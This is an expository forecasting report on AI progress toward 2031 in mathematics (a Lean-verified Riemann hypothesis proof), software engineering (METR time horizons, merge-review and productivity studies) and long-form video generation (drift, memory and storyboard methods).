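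An earlier attempt shows how quickly AI improved. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis when asked, though it found a lesser result about the zeros. Alpöge then worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. One step uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the length of this chain.

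Claude's share of the work grew towards the end, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him there. He said he was offering a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined that statement. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

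The volunteers then exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code in Alpöge's files could interfere, and ran it through several independent proof checkers. These included Lean's kernel, a small program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Two of the other checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound.

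Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis in 2026 without AI, though they would have needed much longer to check the proof.

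### Why mathematics moved so fast

In December 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* predicted that AI would beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success. Mathematics has unusually clear criteria, so it suits the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A model's answers can be checked within minutes, without a laboratory.

This training probably contributed more to the basic skill than formal proofs did, since OpenAI reached olympiad gold without Lean. Lean became more important as proofs outgrew what people could check. Without it, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust 17 million lines from a system that can make mistakes. Within days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of its papers, all from the part without Lean proofs.

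Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of work, and AI has made it much faster. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a multi-year project in 2024 to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says Claude did this in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and a team of Claude agents wrote, proved and checked everything else. Later formal proofs can also build on earlier ones.

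Cheap checking makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct proof, and 500 give more than 99%. Finding the correct one with a checker takes almost no effort. In a field without a checker, someone would have to read all 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are less so because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid this on Navier–Stokes by encouraging groups of agents to explore different approaches.

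Using many agents may matter less as models improve. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says a single agent produced nearly all the October results from a single prompt.

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem answers the question people care about. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework behind particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. After physicists released the Lean code, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model had proved existence only in a weak sense. The official problem description explicitly excludes that sense unless the solver also proves further properties, so the proof can be correct without solving the prize problem.

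### What carries over to other fields

Theoretical computer science has all of these advantages too, and AI advanced there at the same time. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an algorithm can approximate the answer to certain hard problems.

Some software should benefit too. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and Amazon already uses a library of privacy software verified in Lean. But a developer first has to state exactly what the program should do, which is feasible for encryption or a sorting routine and much harder for an app meant to be pleasant to use.

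In experimental science, AI can generate many ideas, but each one may take months to test. The economist Kevin Bryan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies' top priority should be to repeat the October release for medicine, cancer and batteries. A model could propose a thousand drugs as easily as a thousand proofs, but researchers would still need cells, animals and patients to find out which drugs work. Progress would therefore be slower than in mathematics unless AI also became good at predicting the test results.

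It is less clear whether the reasoning itself carries over to other tasks. According to Understanding AI, AI may be close to general superintelligence, or models may keep solving the hardest mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. The mathematical results are consistent with both possibilities.

### What is still a forecast for 2031

AI has not yet reached Hilton's standard of answering, within hours, almost any problem that a mathematician could solve in ten years. OpenAI published results on only about a tenth of the problems in the October run. A good test would fix a public list of open problems in advance and report every failure. Since AI went from minor open problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about a year, it will probably come close to Hilton's standard well before the end of 2031, even at a constant pace.

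Other parts of a mathematician's job are harder to forecast. People chose almost all the important problems that AI solved in 2026. Claude's August result is a small exception, because it came from a side path Claude had not been asked to explore. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The economist Joshua Gans, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification.

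Evidence on whether AI can help develop new mathematical theories is mixed. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined ideas that people had already tried. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that, at first glance, he thought the proof by Alpöge and Claude was "completely different." Mathematicians don't yet understand that proof well enough to say whether it contains a new theory. If it does, AI will have helped to build one five years before the end of this forecast.

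AI is worse at explaining its results than at finding them. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read." Some readers told Cotra that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write a publishable paper on their own. The length of the proofs makes this worse. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents turned 7,654 pages of mathematics into about 16 million lines of Lean, about 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill about 8,000 pages. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard told reporters he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

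Some mathematicians think that devising good definitions and questions differs in kind from proving theorems. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. A program can't check whether a definition is fruitful or a question is deep. Mathematicians may take decades to agree, because the answer depends on what others do with the idea. Without a way to score such work, developers can't easily train a model to do it.

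There are also good reasons to think the difference is only one of degree. Many people once thought solving open problems would need an unusual kind of insight, and models learned to do it anyway. Developers can also measure part of a theory's value, for example by testing whether a new concept shortens many existing proofs. Four other papers in the October release already cited the quasi-Riemann result. Explanations are even easier to test, because researchers can check whether readers can use the method on a new problem. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it.

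The argument from degree seems convincing for explanation, which will probably improve a great deal by 2031, but it is weaker for choosing problems and building theories. AI's successes in 2026 show that it can find new ideas when a checker can test whether they work, but not that it can judge which ideas are worth having. A forecaster could score this by asking whether, by December 31, 2031, at least 50 papers by mathematicians outside AI companies will have used a concept that an AI both defined and proposed studying. The count would miss any theory that took longer to catch on.

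## Programming: from passing tests to finished software

A proof checker can confirm that a whole theorem is true, but programmers rarely have a check that complete. Their tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody thought of, or be so tangled that the next change breaks it. AI systems now pass tests on coding tasks that take people days. People disagree about whether this means they can also produce finished software, which has users and can be repaired and extended for years.

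### Time horizons up to November 2026

The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The table gives results from METR's suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
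| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows are estimates that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its figures. The interval for Mythos comes from Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*.

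The intervals become very wide at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this jump might be a statistical accident. METR's David Rein warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The noise comes from a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose a suite had only five tasks near the limit, each about 16 hours long, and success fell with length as steeply as in the earlier example for o3. Judged on those tasks alone, a model that solved three of the five would have a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon about three times as long, at 80 hours.

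Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. A commenter in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that researchers spent several person-years timing people on the existing tasks and still did not finish. The commenter expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. Most jobs that take more than 16 hours also depend on other people or other work, so researchers learn less about the real job from a self-contained version.

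METR replaced its suite anyway. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives results for public models, and the full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure." According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If people tend to overestimate how long big jobs take, the reported horizon is too long, though the doubling time would be affected less.

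The new suite also has a few tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and had put every model from a year earlier clearly below it.

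### Why two constant paces differ so much

A constant-pace forecast multiplies today's horizon by 2 for every doubling period that fits into five years. If the doubling time is d months, the calculation from 16 hours is

h = 16 × 2^(60/d)

With d = 7, roughly METR's figure for the period since 2019, there are 8.6 doublings. With d = 4, close to its figure for models released since 2023, there are 15, which makes the answer 86 times as large.

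| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6,000 hours | About 15,000 hours |
| 4 months for two years, then 7 months | About 36,000 hours | About 90,000 hours |
| 4 months | About 520,000 hours | About 1.3 million hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the horizons in the middle column are about 3, 18 and 260 years of human work.

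Both paces have occurred in the past. One explanation for the difference is that developers began to expand reinforcement learning quickly in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, argued that this expansion could not last and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months during 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, which is evidence against the prediction for 2026.

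The choice of tasks explains another part of the difference. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper, even though the models had not changed.

Four engineers could do 6,000 hours of work in nine months, which is enough to build the first version of a substantial product. A time horizon of 520,000 hours is much harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, but 520,000 hours is 260 years of full-time work, and no person has ever done that much serial labour. Companies finish projects of that size by dividing them among many people.

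An AI might therefore build a very large product even if its horizon is much shorter than the total labour required. If a company could divide 500,000 hours of work into parts of a few months each, agents with a 6,000-hour horizon could do the parts. They would still have to agree on how the parts fit together and notice when a change to one breaks another. At the four-month pace, the length of a task would stop being the main limit well before 2031. Success would then depend more on whether someone had explained properly what the software should do, and whether the agents could handle everything METR's tasks leave out.

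### What METR's tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks these omissions make the results almost worthless as a guide to AI's effect on jobs. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, so success can't depend much on taste. The agent never has to work with or compete against anyone else. It seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and few mistakes do lasting harm. A team that runs a payment system faces all these difficulties every day.

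Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects lasting months or years, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If either pace continues, the point about length will weaken, but the point about success rates will still hold because a 50% horizon of any length means that many long tasks fail.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a partial check. It estimated how often agents completed the company's researchers' actual tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

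This is evidence against Witkin's stronger claim, because ability on real work is also growing fast. But that ability is far lower than METR's results suggest. OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take roughly two hours, while METR's figure for the best models is about a week. Staff's familiarity with their own code may explain much of the gap. Outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as staff on METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own staff and the same ratio applies, two hours of staff work could correspond to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale.

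The results also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models for users. That code has to work quickly and without interruption for many people, so it is closer to finished software than most of the code in benchmarks.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

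A more direct way to find out whether code is good enough is to show it to the people who would have to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs from GitHub. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

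In this benchmark, an agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human fixed it. According to Epoch AI, the grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests don't measure whether another programmer will understand the change.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

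Maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

Even on this scale, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic grader. When METR counted every change that a reviewer thought was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were still about half of those from the tests.

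The reviewers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poor code that was too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working changes with poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models.

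These reasons affect a forecast differently. If a change passes the tests without fixing the bug, the benchmark has overstated what the AI can do. If the change works but ignores the project's style, better instructions might be enough, and METR thinks they would solve many of the remaining problems. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The study therefore doesn't show that these agents were unable to write acceptable code.

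Some of the study's conditions favoured the agents. Reviewers ignored the usual rule that a change must come with its own tests. The repairs were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and bigger changes leave more room for bad design.

Benchmarks can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject another that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a good change for only one problem.

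The trend is the study's least certain result. Reviewers' scores rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, so the study can't establish whether the gap is growing. The newest model in the study was from September 2025, so the results also provide little evidence of how well Mythos or GPT-6 Astra would score.

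AI may eventually change what counts as good code. Maintainers want short, conventional code because people have to read it later. If only agents read it, some of these preferences might stop mattering. Others, such as avoiding duplication, would still matter. If a program does the same thing in five places, an agent, like a person, may correct four of them and miss the fifth.

### Whether programmers finish more work

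The first careful trial suggested that AI made good programmers slower. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR later wrote that the low quality of such solutions made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

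METR revised this finding in February 2026 with results from a second trial, begun in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the trial alone did not prove that AI helped.

METR nevertheless thought that AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than these numbers showed. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join the trial and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. A trial that loses the people and tasks with the most to gain will underestimate the benefit. The same problem will make later trials harder, because researchers can measure AI's effect only if some developers agree to work without it.

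A much larger study followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of pull requests per developer doubled and that the firm did not later undo a larger share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply junk. But developers who know managers are counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. Firms also undo changes mainly when they cause obvious trouble, so code that is merely hard to maintain may stay for years.

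MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports findings by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

These studies are consistent with each other. METR timed experts on whole tasks in code they already knew, where an assistant helps least, and it used 2025 models. Demirer and colleagues compared code changes with finished products, while He and colleagues counted changes. AI also improved between the studies. Together, they suggest that AI now lets programmers write much more code, but that most of the extra code doesn't lead to more software in use.

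### Where the gain goes

Writing code is one step in a longer process. Someone decides what to build, writes it, reviews it, tests it together with everything else, releases it and then persuades people to use it. If writing takes a share c of the total time and AI makes that step k times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/k)

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, c must then be about 0.36, which is close to Narayanan's estimate of a third.

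The match could be partly luck, since 180% is the top of the range the economists found, and some projects begun with AI may not have reached a release yet. But the formula explains how a very large gain in one step can become a small one overall. It also implies that once k is large, further progress in writing code adds almost nothing to the overall gain, and the remaining gains must come from the other steps.

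Code review is probably the next obstacle. A person who receives twice as many changes must spend twice as long on them, read them less carefully or let a queue build up. AI can help with reviewing too, but somebody has to trust the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says work by OpenAI's agents can look complete and still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Finding such a mistake may take longer than writing the code would have.

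Downloads also depend on users' limited time, and a second app for the same purpose may add little even if it is well made. Part of the gap between how much code is written and how much software is used would therefore remain even if programmers were perfect, so that part is not evidence of a weakness in AI.

Download counts also miss software that people write for themselves. OpenAI's researchers can now build an experimental tool in a day instead of several, and nobody outside the company will install it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. These answers are opinions, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. But the company also spends money on the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices.

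### A milestone for 2031

A demanding test of finished software would be for an AI to build a large product and then maintain it for a year without human engineers. To make this scorable, a forecaster could require that by December 31, 2031:

- an AI system has built a product from a description of what its users need, and the product has had at least 100,000 monthly users for twelve months;
- people have set the product's goals and reported problems as customers would, but no person has read, written or approved its code;
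- the product has gained new features during the year, stayed online at least 99.9% of the time and had no serious security failure;
- the company announced the attempt in advance, and an outside auditor has confirmed the record.

Announcing attempts in advance prevents a company from launching a thousand products in secret and presenting only the one that survived. A single success would still show only that AI can do this, so an employer would also want to know how many of the announced attempts failed.

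AI systems seem closer to being able to build finished software than to maintain it. Google said in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt, though outsiders could not inspect the code. Maintenance takes longer to demonstrate, because bad decisions may not cause trouble until months later.

Whether the present pace is enough depends on which pace one means. With the same slope as in the o3 example, an AI with a 6,000-hour horizon would complete a 2,000-hour task about 72% of the time, and one with a 520,000-hour horizon would complete it 99% of the time. These are chances of passing tests, and the merge study is a reason to expect less from real projects. Epoch AI's forecast from 2025 was also uncertain about open-ended projects.

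Patel and Narayanan are sceptical for different reasons. Patel gave only even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032, so he should put the milestone somewhat below 50%. But software may be an unusually favourable case, because a programming team records nearly everything it does in the code, the tests and the history of changes. An agent can reread in minutes what a person would have to remember. Narayanan's objection is about the parts of an engineer's job other than writing code. He could accept that AI will be technically able to meet the milestone and still expect almost every company to keep its engineers.

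People who think acceleration has begun expect success well before the deadline. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives forecasts of when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, each about a year and a half earlier than his forecast three months before. Their group has since moved its forecasts for AI research even earlier.

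Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon that he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Naam estimated from METR's chart that Mythos had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, though METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from four hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, one working year, in spring 2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there around the middle of 2031. The product must have users by the end of 2030 to complete its twelve months in time, so by this standard AI would meet the milestone easily at the faster pace and miss it at the slower one.

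## Video: from short clips to long films

In a film, as in a large program, early choices constrain later ones. If a character loses a glove in the second minute, that hand should still be bare in the ninth. Programmers can catch some mistakes of this kind with tests, but filmmakers usually have to find them by watching the film.

Long-form video here means generated video that runs for several minutes or more with consistent characters, places and plot. AI can already make convincing clips of 15 to 30 seconds. People disagree about whether bigger models and more compute will be enough to produce long films, or whether that requires something clip generators lack, such as a memory of the story and a way to judge whether a scene works.

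In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there was about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a 4-minute video with at least two characters, "somewhat-coherent plot beats" and no glaring visual faults. She gave about a 20% chance that it could make a film of over 10 minutes that she could not easily tell apart from the shorts that get into film festivals. If the budget matters, she assumes the AI can spend about as much as a person would charge for the same job.

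### How a video generator works

Raw video contains too much data for a model to handle directly. At 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames a second, one second has about 6.4 million pixels. Developers therefore train an encoder, which compresses video into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent space, and a decoder, which turns the grid back into video. Suppose the encoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and the generator treats each two-by-two block of the grid as one patch. One second of video then becomes 6,240 patches, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels for a quarter of a second.

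The generator produces these patches by diffusion, which means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. In training, developers mix the latent version of a real clip, Z, with noise, ε:

Z_t = (1 − t) · Z + t · ε

At t = 0 the clip is clean, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The model receives the noised clip Z_t and a text description, and learns to predict ε − Z, the direction from the clip Z to the noise ε. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained its generator this way. To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and takes steps opposite to the predicted direction.

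At each step, every patch uses information from the others through a calculation called attention, which is how a character's two shoes end up the same colour. Attention compares every pair of patches, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the clip's length. In the example above, 30 seconds of video has about 187,000 patches. Ten minutes has 20 times as many patches, and therefore 400 times as many pairs. According to *Vorch-Director* (2026), a single pass that compares every pair cannot produce videos even about a minute long.

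Developers can reduce the computation by skipping most of the pairs. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, each shot attends to all its own patches but only to the first latent frame of the other shots in the same pass. This takes much less computation, but a detail that appears only in the middle of one shot may not reach the next.

### Why long videos drift

Most systems make a long video in chunks, each continuing from the last frames of the one before. *AlayaWorld* (2026) explains why errors build up from chunk to chunk. Developers often train the model to continue clean footage, but in use it has to continue its own output, which already contains small errors. It carries those errors forward and adds new ones.

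In one example from *Reference Forcing* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a red jacket slowly turns orange. Many fast generators learn only to make each window of a few seconds look realistic, and an orange jacket looks as realistic as a red one. To save computing, these generators also attend to only a short stretch of recent video. *LongLive-RAG* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage becomes irreversible once every frame in that stretch is wrong, because the generator has no correct frame to refer back to. Motion can also degrade, and *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists videos that slow down until the picture freezes.

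Plots drift because recent frames don't show everything that happened earlier. They may show a woman at a door, for example, but not that she gave away the key two minutes before. *Better Call CineCrew* (2026) identifies changing identities and props that appear from nowhere as the main continuity failures when a system joins many clips into a film.

### Giving the generator a memory

The first frames of a video are a natural reference because they haven't had time to drift. LongLive, an open video model, keeps its first chunk available along with the two most recent ones. But when the model attends more to the first chunk, it attends less to the recent chunks, which carry the motion. One version that Zhao and colleagues tried kept the subject very consistent but reduced motion by 36%.

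To solve this, the researchers gave the first frames a separate attention path. During training, a slow "teacher" version of the model uses other software to find each region of a new frame and match it to the same region in the first frames. A faster "student" version learns to imitate the result without that software. A learned gate, w, takes values between 0 and 1 and closes the path for anything absent from the first frames.

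The method also repairs the model's memory of recent video. For each patch that matches one in the first frames, it changes the stored appearance V to

V + w · (V₀ − V)

where V₀ is the appearance at the start. If w is 0.8, the stored jacket moves four-fifths of the way from orange back to red. Zhao and colleagues leave the newest chunk alone, because correcting it makes the video flicker.

Once a scene was under way, the subject's likeness to the first frame declined about 30% less over two minutes than with LongLive alone, while motion stayed about the same. The researchers also made two-hour videos in which the subject and background remained stable. This is an impressive reduction in drift, but a video that still resembles its first frame after two hours can't tell much of a story. A character who enters in the third minute has no reference, and scenes with several similar people remain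 difficult.

Hu and colleagues store everything the generator has made so far and let it retrieve the useful parts, though these may have drifted too. *AlayaWorld* describes another approach, which is to add typical errors to the training footage so that the model learns to recover from them.

### Keyframes and storyboards

Films also have cuts, so continuing smoothly from the last frame isn't enough. After a cut, the camera may be behind the same person, or in a different room. Some systems first make keyframes, one still picture for each shot, and then animate each picture. Errors can't build up from shot to shot this way, but a person or a program still has to make the pictures match each other.

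Lu and colleagues compared several approaches on CaT-MBench, a benchmark with 92 test stories drawn from real films. Each story has six to twelve shots and lasts at most a minute. An AI judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a returning character is still the same person. When a story requires a new camera position, a system gets credit for consistency only if it changes the position, because otherwise it could score well by repeating the same picture.

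| System | How it makes shots | Planned camera changes made | Character checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | Each shot separately | 99.6% | 22.7% |
| In-Context LoRA | Keyframes first | 96.1% | 16.8% |
| StoryDiffusion | Keyframes first | 82.5% | 30.0% |
| HoloCine | Several shots in one pass | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| StoryMem | Memory of earlier frames | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| CaT-Movie | Storyboard and memory | 97.4% | 65.1% |

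StoryMem kept its characters consistent partly by copying earlier images, and it repeated the earlier framing at 114 of the 674 planned changes. HoloCine and a similar system, MultiShotMaster, passed 62–83% of character checks between shots made in the same pass, but only 28–30% between shots from different passes, even when the shots were three to ten seconds apart. The break between passes caused the drop, not the elapsed time. Longer passes should therefore help a great deal, which supports the view that scale will be enough.

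CaT-Movie gets around the break with a written record. A language model turns the request into a storyboard that lists every character, place and object, along with what each character wears and holds in each shot. Ordinary code carries these facts forward and, when a character returns, looks up an earlier frame to use as a reference. It gives priority to frames that come after the character's last change of clothes, include few other people and show the face clearly. With this record, the system passed 61–63% of character checks however long the character had been away.

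The same study suggests that the remaining difficulty lies mostly in the video generator. On a smaller set of stories, the storyboard stated 91% of the changes that the plot required, such as a character putting down a bag, but the generator showed only 69% of those, so only about 63% of the required changes appeared in the video. Larger generators did better: systems built on a model with 1.3 billion parameters made 27–37% of the requested changes, while those built on 14-billion-parameter models made 45–69%, though the larger models were also a newer version.

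Scale thus seems to help the generator follow the script, while keeping a face the same over a whole film depends more on record-keeping. Neither seems to require a scientific breakthrough. But 65% is a poor result for stories of a minute or less. The comparison did not include the best commercial generators, which might score higher.

### Agents that direct and review

An agent can take over more of the filmmaker's job. *CineForge* (2026) describes one that divides a story into small facts, plans the scenes and shots, and records where each character stands and which way they look. It then generates the clips, reviews them and the finished episode, and redoes the parts that fail.

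The agent also learns from one production to the next. When the same fault appears in several films, the agent traces it to the earliest stage that could have caused it. For example, if plot events are missing, it might propose a rule that every event must have a shot. It adopts a rule only after comparing results with and without it.

These changes raised the average rating by about 9%, from 4.024 to 4.380, and reduced the agent's calls to a reviewing model by 37% on new stories. The rating came from an automatic judge that agreed with experts on about 81% of comparisons between two videos. That is accurate enough to show progress across many films, but an agent that relied on such a judge to approve every shot would let many mistakes through.

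### What the leading products can do

The length of video that models can generate in a single pass has grown quickly. On July 31, 2026, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* introduced Seedance 2.5, which generates up to 30 seconds at once, twice as much as its predecessor. Users can extend the result repeatedly to several minutes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on November 5, generates up to 15 seconds, up from 10 in the late-August version.

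Generating video is now cheap. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) gives the price as $0.07 per second at 720p, so ten minutes would cost $42 if every clip were usable. Google admits Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash still struggles with fast sports, complex physics and rapid changes of script.

Some companies offer much longer videos. In October, the start-up Higgsfield raised its limit from about one minute to more than ten, according to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026). Videos that long may not stay coherent to the end.

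The best-known video rankings don't show how well models can make long films, because they rest on blind votes between short clips. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models on animating a still picture without sound, Google's Gemini Omni Flash leads MiniMax H3, a model anyone can download, by 12 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Google's clip about 52% of the time. *PersonaShot* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 segments, found a clear gap between how good videos look and how consistent their characters stay across shots.

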